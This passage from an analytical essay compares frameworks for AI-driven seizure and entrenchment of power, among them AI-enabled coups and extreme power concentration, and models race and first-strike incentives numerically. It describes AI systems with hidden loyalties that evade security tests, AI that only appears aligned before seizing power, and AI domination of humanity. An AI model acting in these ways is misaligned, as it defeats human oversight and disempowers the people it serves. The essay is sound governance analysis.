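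The date of the point of no return also depends on who is trying to act and what they can do. Kokotajlo's definition refers to people working to reduce AI risk, most of whom don't command armies or own data centres. They might lose all their influence while a president could still shut down the whole industry.

These objections are right, but they matter little for the use Kokotajlo had in mind. Someone deciding whether to start a six-year degree needs to know roughly how much influence will be left in six years, and an error of a few months won't matter. The objections are more serious for anyone who uses the concept to date the end of human control, because "no return" can sound like a description of the whole world, which makes it easy to overlook people who still have some means of resisting.

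### Seizing one country

Many stories about a DSA treat the leading country or company as a single actor. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group or one person within a country could use AI to illegitimately "seize control of a sovereign state". In conventional coups, soldiers or other elites seize power by force or the threat of force. In what political scientists call backsliding, a head of state works within the political system to remove checks on their own power, which in extreme cases ends in an executive coup.

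Unlike most military coups, an executive coup may not have a specific date. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson gave the example of Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020. Near the end of such a process, people might agree that a coup had taken place without agreeing on when.

A coup can succeed with far less than a decisive advantage. According to Davidson and colleagues, 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 troops did the same in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson explains this with the political scientist Naunihal Singh's argument that soldiers don't want to fight each other, so in a crisis most try to join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize radio stations, announce that they have already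 won, and rely on nobody daring to contradict them. Davidson thinks a plotter might likewise succeed if 10 percent of a military's AI systems obeyed and the other 90 percent did nothing.

Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI could make coups easier. An institution's AI systems could be openly loyal only to its leader, so that no soldier or official could refuse an order. They could be secretly loyal to someone else, such as the head of the company that built them, and pass this loyalty on to the systems they design. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

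One of their scenarios combines all three. The director of an American government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. They build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system, and security tests miss it. The armed forces deploy drones and tanks with this loyalty, and robots surround the White House when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict.

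In this story, the United States has a lead over other countries both before and after the coup, so the concept of a DSA doesn't capture the coup, which is the most important event. Kokotajlo's concept also helps by directing attention to when it became too late to prevent the coup. That may have been when the army deployed the drones, or earlier, when the hidden loyalty first passed from one AI system to the next.

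### What happens after the coup

Davidson and colleagues have three worries about the aftermath of a coup. The new ruler could replace every human supporter, including close allies, with loyal AI, and would then be free to commit atrocities those supporters would have resisted. If the coup happened in the country leading in AI, the ruler might then control the rest of the world. Coup leaders could also "potentially stay in power indefinitely" by using AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals.

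The report suggests several ways the ruler of one country could come to control the world. The ruler might stop other countries from developing powerful AI, invent weapons that changed the strategic balance as much as nuclear weapons did, keep the economy growing faster than everyone else's, or take control of solar energy in space. *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post announcing the report, suggests that somebody who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup in the leading country first. The plotter would have to get past that country's own soldiers, courts and voters to seize it, and then past other countries' nuclear weapons to seize the world.

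According to a footnote that cites "AGI and Lock-in", coup leaders with complete global dominance could lock in their control. If they controlled only one state, outsiders could prevent this, though states might sign treaties not to interfere with each other and lock those in as well. So whether rule over one state becomes permanent depends on whether its leaders go on to gain global dominance or secure such a treaty.

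Seizing a country doesn't guarantee keeping it either. Davidson told AXRP about a coup in Ghana where the military handed power back to a more democratic government because so many parts of society were dissatisfied. He thinks AI could change this by letting a ruler replace people who refuse to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) similarly argues that automated police forces, intelligence services and armies would be less able to refuse particular orders and less likely to overthrow a government. This supports premise 4, that the winning side stays together, better than a large lead over foreign countries could.

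*AI-Enabled Coups* is much more detailed about how people could seize power than about how they would keep it. On the podcast, Davidson said that once people seize control "they just hang onto control", and that it wasn't hard to tell a story in which this lasted for a very long time. But that doesn't show such an outcome is likely, and his own analysis gives two reasons to doubt it.

Secret loyalties can threaten the new ruler as well as the old one. A president who takes power with loyal robots has to trust whoever built them, and if a few percent of the robots obey the builder, the builder can attempt the next coup. Hidden loyalties are hard to detect, which makes it easier to take power but also harder to feel safe afterward. A ruler with better detection tools than anyone else would have less to fear, but would still have to trust the AI that ran the tests.

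The other is that the AI might only appear to be aligned with the ruler. Davidson and colleagues write that the coup might then succeed only until the AI systems seized power themselves.

### Concentration without a coup

Rose Hadshar, one of the three authors, thinks power could also become extremely concentrated without a coup. In an interview with Qureshi in December 2025, she described three processes that could strengthen each other: deliberate power grabs, growing economic inequality, and damage to people's ability to understand what is happening. Her scenario begins with a few companies and governments whose AI does the work of tens or hundreds of millions of people. They turn public opinion against their opponents and make deals with other powerful organisations, rather than building robot armies. Meanwhile, staff cuts leave fewer and fewer people in charge of each organisation.

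In Hadshar's version of this for the United States, elections continue. Small groups within the parties still choose the candidates, but they increasingly rely on biased AI systems run by big technology companies, so the candidates tend to approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, and whoever offers voters the best state benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes.

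This story has no seizure of power that could be given a date. It also shows how AI could reduce most people's bargaining power. Today, someone who wants to run a huge company or invade a country needs many people to cooperate, so workers have leverage because they can strike, and soldiers because they can refuse to fight. They would lose that leverage if nobody needed them.

Qureshi objected that earlier regimes of this kind, including Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, all eventually fell. Hadshar replied, much as Bostrom and MacAskill have argued, that a single global power would have no rivals to bring it down, and that several powers might use AI to make a division of the world's resources permanent. This is a good answer about foreign pressure, but it doesn't settle whether the American oligarchs could keep their position at home. If voters could still legally remove them and the army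 would respect the result, one surprising election might end their rule.

Hadshar also accepted that almost everyone would lose from such an outcome and that AI might help large numbers of people to coordinate against it. She thought that worlds in which powerful people deliberately sought control were more worrying, and probably closer to the one we will get. Coups therefore remain as important under her argument, but somebody who watched only for them could miss a similar loss of control.

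### Three conditions for extreme power concentration

A framework that covers both Hadshar's oligarchs and a military coup can't require a seizure of power. Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even against resistance. Extreme AI-driven power concentration has three components. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and their position becomes structurally entrenched, in a self-sustaining order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

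| Component | Ways it could happen |
|---|---|
| Acquisition of power | Access to better AI than anyone else, gained gradually, in an intelligence explosion, or at once by hacking or force; control of chips and data centres; gaining more from the same AI than others can |
| Disempowerment of the majority | Coups, repression and the erosion of democracy; loss of income from work; military coercion; control over what people know and believe |
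| Structural entrenchment | A leader who no longer needs a ruling coalition; workers and soldiers whom nobody needs; a lead that rivals can't close; values fixed in AI systems; dependence on AI |

Some of the conditions for acquisition are already present. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia accounted for 83 percent of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of AI computing power. These figures don't show that the companies are disempowering most people, let alone that nobody could take their position away.

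In this framework, a DSA is one possible means of military coercion. Somebody could therefore disempower the majority without one, for example by controlling AI services that every government and industry depended on. A country could also use a DSA to rule the world for 30 years and then lose control. That country would have been a singleton on the present reading of Bostrom's definition, but its rule would not have been extreme power concentration because it was never entrenched.

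*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentrated power alone doesn't establish that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a leading company might try to remove some of those corrections by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or using its influence to shape national and international regulation. Patents expire, and a later government could change the rules, so these steps would prolong a lead without necessarily entrenching it.

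The mechanisms of entrenchment largely match the sources of past instability listed in "AGI and Lock-in", such as foreign rivals, ageing rulers and disloyal soldiers. Stead and Hobbs add that a society might become unable to function without AI. Of the four frameworks, only theirs has a separate account of why power might last.

They are less precise about how long domination might last. Their definition requires an order that "cannot" be meaningfully contested or reversed, but the mechanisms they list only make power hard to contest or override. A ruler who is very hard to remove might last for 50 years with a small chance of losing power each year, but for permanent rule that chance would have to keep shrinking. As with the all-future reading of a singleton, it is also impossible to tell whether an order meets the definition while it is still in power.

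The components also overlap. A growing lead in AI helps an actor acquire power and is also listed as a mechanism of entrenchment. Stead and Hobbs say that their mechanisms needn't be mutually exclusive or exhaustive. The overlap doesn't matter if the components are used as a list of things to watch, but anyone who multiplied their probabilities as if they were independent would get a misleading result. Because the definition refers to a majority of people, a dictator who permanently enslaved one large country might not meet it if most of humanity lived elsewhere.

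### Does AI gaining power mean that humans lose it?

Stead and Hobbs treat acquiring power and disempowering others as separate steps. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales argues that the two are also separate when AI systems themselves acquire power. He distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do many different things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. If one party has illegitimate power over another, the other is disempowered by definition. But a party can gain power-to without disempowering anyone. A researcher who cured cancer would become rich and able to do more, and the patients would be able to do more too.

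The usual argument that AI will seek power concerns power-to. Money, technology and other resources are useful for almost any goal, so an AI that pursues goals has reason to acquire them. Anyone who concludes directly from this that humans will lose power has switched from one sense of "power" to the other. They also need to show that AI would take resources people need or use its abilities to control people.

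Bales separates three things that humans could lose:

- Domination means that AI has illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves.
- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

AI systems might control almost all the resources of the Milky Way without ruling humans. They might leave the Earth to humans, who could live well and govern themselves but would have no influence over most of civilisation. This might happen because the AI systems cared a little about people, or because humans had weapons that could survive a first strike and made attacking the Earth too risky.

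Bales also gives a reason why AI might not bother to control people. A weak AI couldn't do it, and a very strong one would have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human resistance. Only an AI between these extremes, in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, would have both the ability and the motive. Even that AI might prefer peaceful trade if it took fewer resources and were safer than force. In a footnote, Bales considers an AI that passes through the zone, disempowers humanity for a while and then leaves people alone because it no longer needs or fears them. In that case, the AI's growing advantage would end its domination, whereas writers on decisive strategic advantage usually expect such an advantage to make domination last.

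This is least likely if the AI has what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals, which cover long periods and vast scales and are always easier to achieve with more resources. Such an AI might take everything people need, even if they posed no threat. Bales accepts that the case for expecting human disempowerment is relatively strong under Bostrom and Yudkowsky's strong assumptions about AI's abilities and goals, but considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative.

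A DSA is closer to power-over than to power-to, because its holder could dominate everyone else. Bales thinks that humans would plausibly be dominated in this potential sense if AI became capable enough and controlled the main military and economic systems. It is harder to say whether the AI would actively exercise that control, as it was for a government with a DSA. The difference between being able to dominate people and actually doing so matters less for coups, since anyone who seizes a country illegitimately gains power over its people. How long they will keep that power is still an open question.

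### The four frameworks in Arden

The stages of Arden's rise and possible fall show where the frameworks differ.

| Framework | Advantage | Seizure | Consolidation | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major strategic advantage (Sotala) | Yes, measured by the harm it could do | Not required | Not covered | Not covered |
| Point of no return (Kokotajlo) | Not required | May come years later | Not covered | Covers lost influence, but only for a particular group |
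| AI-enabled coups (Davidson and colleagues) | Yes, over others in the same country | The main subject | Loyal AI replaces supporters and officials | Discussed briefly as a possibility |
| Extreme power concentration (Stead and Hobbs) | Yes, as acquisition | Possible but not required | Partly, as disempowerment of the majority | Yes, with its own mechanisms |

Arden had an MSA by year 0 at the latest, and any rival with a large nuclear arsenal probably had one too. The concept is more useful for year 12, when the security service splits. Perhaps neither faction can defeat the other, so neither may have a DSA. But both have armed units and the AI that helped to defeat every foreign army, and either could probably start a war that killed ten million people. Each also has a reason to strike before the other is ready, as the rival AIs do in Sotala's argument.

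The point of no return comes at several dates in Arden, because different people lose their influence at different times. A foreign government that wanted to prevent the conquest may have run out of options before year 1, if it no longer had time to protect its radar and command networks. An official in Arden who objected to it might have kept some influence until the government replaced them in year 3. The officers of the security service still had a great deal of influence in year 12.

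The analysis of coups doesn't apply to Arden's victory in year 1, which was a conquest of other countries, but it does apply to year 12. Davidson and colleagues imagine a coup in the leading country followed by an attempt to control the world. A faction that won in Arden would need only the coup, because the old government had already disarmed the world. If the government had replaced its officers with loyal AI after year 5, it might have prevented the split, though it would then have had to trust whoever built the AI.

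By Stead and Hobbs's definition, Arden had acquired power by year 0 and disempowered most of the world's people by year 5. A visitor in year 6 could have checked the mechanisms of entrenchment one at a time. No foreign rival was left to close Arden's lead, but the leaders still depended on a security service made up of people, who could disagree, refuse orders and fight. The visitor couldn't have known that the service would split in year 12, or which side would win, but could have identified it as the weakest point in the leaders' hold on power.

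## What is lost when taking and keeping power are counted as one event

A visitor who decided in year 6 that Arden's rule was permanent would have had no reason to examine its security service. That mistake would have done the visitor little harm. Governments could make the same mistake while deciding whether to race for superintelligence, agree with their rivals to hold back, or attack them, and the harm could be severe.

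### The dominance doctrine

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect whoever builds superintelligence first to gain a DSA and keep the AI under control. Believers in the extinction doctrine expect similar progress but think humanity will lose control of the AI and probably die out as a result. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many jobs without overturning the balance of power.

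The dominance doctrine predicts that once AI does most AI research, even a small lead will keep growing. It predicts that the leader will then use its AI to design weapons that can cheaply disable every rival's defences, and will stop all other AI programmes by threat or by force. Amadori and colleagues write that this would "permanently cement" the leader's dominance, and their footnote to that sentence quotes Bostrom's 2005 definition of a singleton. But the definition only describes an order that can prevent threats to itself, and doesn't show that a successful strike would create one.

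Amadori and colleagues are more careful elsewhere, writing that the winner "may be able to maintain an unassailable world order". They also doubt that a state that won the race would stay stable, especially a democracy. Whoever controlled the superintelligence could override any political or military authority, and an engineer or a hacker could gain that control through a backdoor. They call this a "snap coup". A state could therefore win the race and still lose power.

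### Leads that governments and companies hope to keep

Officials rarely say outright that an AI lead would last forever, and more often leave its length open. In the preamble to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump called it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", according to a summary by the Harvard Kennedy School. He used separate verbs for gaining and keeping dominance, but the phrase doesn't specify how long it would be kept.

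The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* says that winning the AI race "will usher in a new era of human flourishing", which suggests that the race has an end and that the winner's prize lasts. The plan's introduction, reprinted by the think tank CNAS (2025), compares this to winning the space race. The space race is an odd precedent for lasting dominance, because the United States put people on the Moon first, in 1969, but the Soviet Union launched a space station two years later and China operates one today.

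In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that if China couldn't obtain millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful AI, at least temporarily. He thought it was unclear whether this would last, but possible that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help build smarter AI. Amodei treats gaining a lead and keeping it as separate steps, and gives a reason the second might follow from the first. That reason holds only if the feedback from AI helping to build AI is stronger than the follower's copying. The same condition decides whether a lead grows in the RAND model.

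Anthropic's *2028* (2026) recommends tighter export controls so that the United States can "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its favourable scenario, Chinese developers match the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030, so "lock in" here means far less than fixing the long-run future. The paper also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. But it predicts that an advantage in computing power will compound into "a durable lead", and that the lead and the alliance around it will strengthen each other. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of unfounded confidence in its beliefs. That criticism fits the prediction about compounding better than it fits the rest of what the paper says about how long the lead would last.

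Amadori and colleagues quote an earlier, bolder prediction from a pitch deck, in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later rounds of development. Those rounds have barely begun, but at the end of 2026 several American companies were still within months of one another, and the leading Chinese developers had not fallen far behind.

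In December testimony to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) named access to advanced chips as the most important controllable factor that could let China "close the gap". The testimony therefore describes a lead that can be lost and must be constantly maintained, since a rival could close it by buying chips.

Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that middle powers (countries other than the United States and China) "will never be able to catch up" if frontier models keep needing colossal resources and also learn to improve themselves. These conditions explain why the gap would grow while they hold, but they don't support "never", since the leading country could reach the limits of the technology or its government could fall apart.

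Some of the pressure to race comes from people with something to sell. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* the day after Trump's inauguration to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later, Wang co-wrote a paper warning that an attempt to win outright would probably provoke an attack.

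### Why rivals might strike first

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage a state could gain. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, for instance by destroying their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but they would still have a working nuclear deterrent. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also defeat that deterrent, leaving its rivals at its mercy.

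They write that a first mover's advantage might persist "for years—or indefinitely", and that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Rivals who expect this may be tempted to act "before their window closes". Besides Bertrand Russell's proposal about the Soviet Union, one precedent is from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme.

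Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a state worried about a rival's AI project could escalate. It would begin with espionage, then secretly tamper with the rival's training data or chips, then openly attack the power supply or cooling of its data centres. If all that failed, it might fire missiles at the data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists, because data centres are easy to sabotage and burying them would take years longer and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

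"For years" and "indefinitely" give a rival very different reasons to escalate. Suppose a government thinks that its opponent has a 90 percent chance of winning the race soon. A temporary defeat would cost it 10 and a permanent one 100, and it puts the chance that the defeat would be permanent at q. The expected cost of waiting is then

0.9 × (10 + 90q) = 9 + 81q.

Suppose also that sabotage would certainly stop the opponent, with a loss of 5 from retaliation and damaged trust. It would be worth doing even if q were zero, since 5 is less than 9. Now suppose that the opponent's security made sabotage impossible and only a missile attack could stop the project, with a loss of 40 because it might start a wider war. The attack would be worth it only if q were above about 0.38. Faced with the same data centre, a government that put q at 0.9 would attack and one that put it at 0.1 would not.

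MAIM depends on the belief that defeat would be permanent. Few governments would risk a war to prevent a lead they expected to last five years, so the threat of missiles is most credible when everyone holds this belief. The same belief makes somebody more likely to carry out the threat.

*Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that pushing to win would be a major blunder even if American superintelligence were certain to stay contained and docile. It asks American readers to imagine that China is ahead. The exercise is useful because an American who would want to do almost anything to stop a Chinese project should expect Chinese officials to feel the same about an American one.

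### Why the race may defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to superintelligence from the same assumptions used to justify the race. It accepts that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. But it argues that anyone who believes this should expect the race to be disastrous, because the winner would have to avoid a war, keep control of its AI and preserve its own political system.

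The danger of war follows from the first assumption, since rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons rivals might not attack. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then nobody would need to race them. The leader might hide its progress, but a project that needs so much energy, hardware and staff would be hard to hide. Or the rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for the leader to risk slowing down for safety.

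They also argue that a decisive advantage requires a very sudden jump in ability, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. A sudden jump leaves the least time to work out how to control the AI. The few people who did control it would also have a decisive advantage over their own country, so a race to protect liberal democracy could end it at home.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if both sides understand these dangers, they face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability a state gives to its rival holding back, the state should hold back when 10p is greater than 2p + (1 − p), or when p is greater than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman therefore put much of their hope in verification, which would let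 each side check that the other is keeping its word.

The payoff of 2 for racing alone is low because Katzke and Futerman expect the lone racer to run into war, loss of control or a coup. Someone who thought the racer could avoid all three and rule forever would put the payoff above 10. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies as being in this position. Employees of several of them had signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown, and one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down".

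In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the decision to build superintelligence can depend on whether a rival's dominance would be permanent. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one and then either lose control of it or gain a decisive advantage. A state that cares above all about its own survival goes ahead, because a 10 percent risk of disaster is smaller than a 20 percent risk. This comparison treats Chinese dominance as exactly as bad as human extinction. Suppose instead that China would keep control of its AI, and that its dominance would end after some decades and be a third as bad as extinction. The 20 percent risk would then be equivalent to about a 7 percent risk of extinction, and the United States should stop.

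Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that the winner would get a DSA at all. They think the leader might have to be many levels ahead, say at level 30 when its rivals are at level 15, though people often imagine a single level of AI that beats everything below it. Such a lead would be hard to achieve if rivals could steal the leader's models. AI companies' security was generally thought to be at level two or three out of five, and only level five is safe against a determined major state. Even a leader with a well-behaved AI could face a catastrophe years later, because misuse or misalignment might appear only with more powerful systems.

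The paper's payoff tables support its conclusion less than it suggests. In the racers' view, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. The paper cuts the payoff of a mutual race to 1 because of the added risks, and the lone racer's to 3 because winning may not bring a decisive strategic advantage. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But under the new payoffs, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back (3 either way), and better by racing if its rival races (1 instead of 0). Any doubt that the rival will hold back would therefore favour racing.

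The numbers are meant only as a ranking, and the case for restraint also relies on the claim that restraint makes a rival more likely to hold back. If the rival would hold back 80 percent of the time in response to restraint and 50 percent in response to racing, restraint would be worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and racing 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. The argument can therefore work, but it depends heavily on how much each side influences the other.

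### What racing is worth if the lead might not last

An invented example shows how the value of a race changes with the chance that the lead is permanent. Suppose that a country which races has a 0.5 chance of gaining the lead, a 0.4 chance of seeing its rival gain it and a 0.1 chance of a catastrophe worth −100. A permanent lead is worth 100 and a temporary one 10, with the opposite sign if the rival has it. If a lead is permanent with chance q, its expected value is 100q + 10(1 − q), or 10 + 90q. Racing is then worth

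0.5 × (10 + 90q) − 0.4 × (10 + 90q) − 10 = 9q − 9.

Suppose the country could instead sign an agreement worth −3, because it would delay some of the benefits of AI and leave some risk of cheating. Racing is better only if 9q − 9 is greater than −3, so q must exceed two-thirds. Someone who assumes that whoever takes the lead will keep it sets q to 1 and races, while someone who thinks the lead has an even chance of lasting signs the agreement.

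A supporter of racing could fairly reply that being cheated would also be much worse if a lead were permanent, so the value of the agreement should fall as q rises. Suppose the delay lowers the payoff by 2 and there is a 10 percent chance that the rival cheats and gains the lead. The agreement is then worth −2 − 0.1 × (10 + 90q), or −3 − 9q, and racing is better once q exceeds just one-third. Better verification would raise the threshold again.

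The country could also hold back alone. If the rival then had a 0.95 chance of gaining the lead and a 0.05 chance of causing a catastrophe, holding back would be worth −14.5 − 85.5q.

| Chance that a lead is permanent | Racing | Agreement with a fixed cost | Agreement with a 10% chance of cheating | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | −3 | −3 | −14.5 |
| One-third | −6 | −3 | −6 | −43 |
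| Two-thirds | −3 | −3 | −9 | −71.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | −12 | −100 |

With these numbers, racing is better than holding back alone, whatever the value of q. But when an agreement is possible, assuming permanence can lead a government to dismiss one it should sign.

The example also assumes that the winning country is still the same country afterwards. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead treat preventing authoritarian power grabs as a separate challenge for a hypothetical American national project, alongside others such as staying ahead, avoiding war, keeping control of the AI and converting the lead into a decisive advantage. They rate the risks of war and of a bad lock-in as high for such a project, and the risk of a bad lock-in as moderate even for the global halt that they prefer.

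Suppose a domestic faction has a chance c of seizing the country's permanent lead, and its rule is worth −100 to everyone else. The value of racing becomes (9 − 100c)q − 9. If c is 9 percent, permanence no longer adds anything to the case for racing. If c is 20 percent, racing gets worse as q rises and never beats the original agreement. So the prospect of permanent rule supports racing only if a domestic faction is very unlikely to seize the lead.

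### Other harms that drop out of view

People who think of domination as inherently permanent may pay too little attention to domination that ends. In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that losing the race would be much less frightening if AI didn't provide a DSA, since other nations couldn't be dominated and "may catch up in time". This leaves out a middle case, in which the winner dominates everyone but loses control 15 years later. The two authors partly allow for it elsewhere, saying that an opponent with a DSA would be a grave threat even if its domination didn't last.

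The middle case could be terrible. Hitler's regime lasted only 12 years, but in that time it murdered about six million Jews and started a war that killed tens of millions of people. An AI or a government with a major strategic advantage could do comparable harm without ever ruling the world. So could a state that used the subnuclear dominance described by Hendrycks and colleagues to shut off another country's power and water.

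In the race example, a temporary defeat was worth −10. If it were worth −60 and a temporary victory were still worth 10, racing would be worth 29q − 29, and it would beat the agreement, worth −3, only if q exceeded about 0.9. Someone who treats a temporary defeat as a minor setback will therefore undervalue agreements, and may also undervalue defences that would make a short occupation or blackout less deadly, such as bunkers, reserves and backup power.

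The opposite mistake is to overlook power that lasts although nobody seized it. Katzke and Futerman think a leader is unlikely to pull away gradually, because those falling behind would see it coming and intervene, and because gradual gains tend to spread across borders. This may be right about military advantage. But in the RAND model, a small lead can grow for decades before anyone can be sure that it won't close, so those falling behind might not see it coming.

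Hendrycks and colleagues describe something close to Sotala's gradual takeover, in which people hand power to AI systems through many decisions that each save time or money, "not through a dramatic coup". Governments would have little choice but to automate their armies, because an army that wasn't automated would be outmatched.

A country could gain lasting influence over others in the same way. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, American AI becomes the backbone of the world economy, and its success attracts more allies, customers and talent. That might be a good outcome, but a customer country that later wanted to leave might find that its hospitals, banks and armed forces no longer worked without American models. Guarding against a first strike would not prevent this. The country would have needed to keep other suppliers, or staff who could still do the work.

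Treating taking and keeping power as one event can also make people fatalistic about what follows a seizure. Believers in the extinction doctrine generally hold that activating an unaligned superintelligence is irreversible. This is plausible if the AI is vastly more capable than every human institution, but much less plausible for human rulers, especially in the first days. In August 1991, a group of Soviet leaders detained President Gorbachev and declared themselves in charge, but crowds gathered around the Russian parliament, troops did not storm it, and the coup collapsed within three days. Officers who believed that a seizure settles everything would have had less reason to hesitate. Even after an irreversible loss of control to AI, people might have time to affect what happens to them. Amadori and colleagues quote the researcher David Dalrymple, who thought such a loss could come within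 one to five years but put human extinction 10 to 20 years away.

### When the merged concept is good enough

Treating seizure and permanent rule as one event makes the danger easier to explain. A minister with ten minutes to learn about superintelligence can understand "whoever wins rules forever" at once, but may not follow an adviser who begins with hazard rates and five premises. If the choice is between ignoring the danger and exaggerating how long it would last, exaggerating may be the lesser mistake.

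Counting taking and keeping power as one event may not be much of an exaggeration if everything happens very fast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. Katzke and Futerman's argument supports this, since if a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump, it would mostly arise when events move quickly. If an AI disabled every rival's weapons on a Monday, and loyal machines had already replaced the winner's soldiers and police, there might be nobody left to resist by Friday. A historian would then lose little by giving the seizure and the consolidation the same date.

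But speed doesn't make the result last. The order in this example would be secure because the machines were loyal before Monday, and it would be just as secure if the conquest had taken five years. If the machines only seemed loyal, or if they obeyed two generals who later quarrelled, an order established in a week could still collapse in year 12. A fast takeover does deny outsiders time to regroup, so the merged concept is more accurate about foreign rivals than about the winner's own side.

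The merged concept also suits worst-case planning by people who want to prevent any takeover. With the values used above, a rival's takeover with a 10 percent chance of being permanent has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, and more than half of this comes from the permanent case. A planner who assumed permanence would put the loss at 100, which is about five times too high. But this mistake would mainly lead the planner to spend too much on protecting missile submarines, securing AI models or stopping coups, all of which are worth doing anyway.

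The same habit is dangerous when someone is deciding whether to race or to attack. If two governments each plan for the worst, each will assume that the other's lead would be permanent and so have a reason to strike first. A consistent worst-case planner must also assume the worst about the race itself, including nuclear war and human extinction.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who before the first atomic test set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The 10 percent chance of catastrophe in the race example is more than 30,000 times as high.
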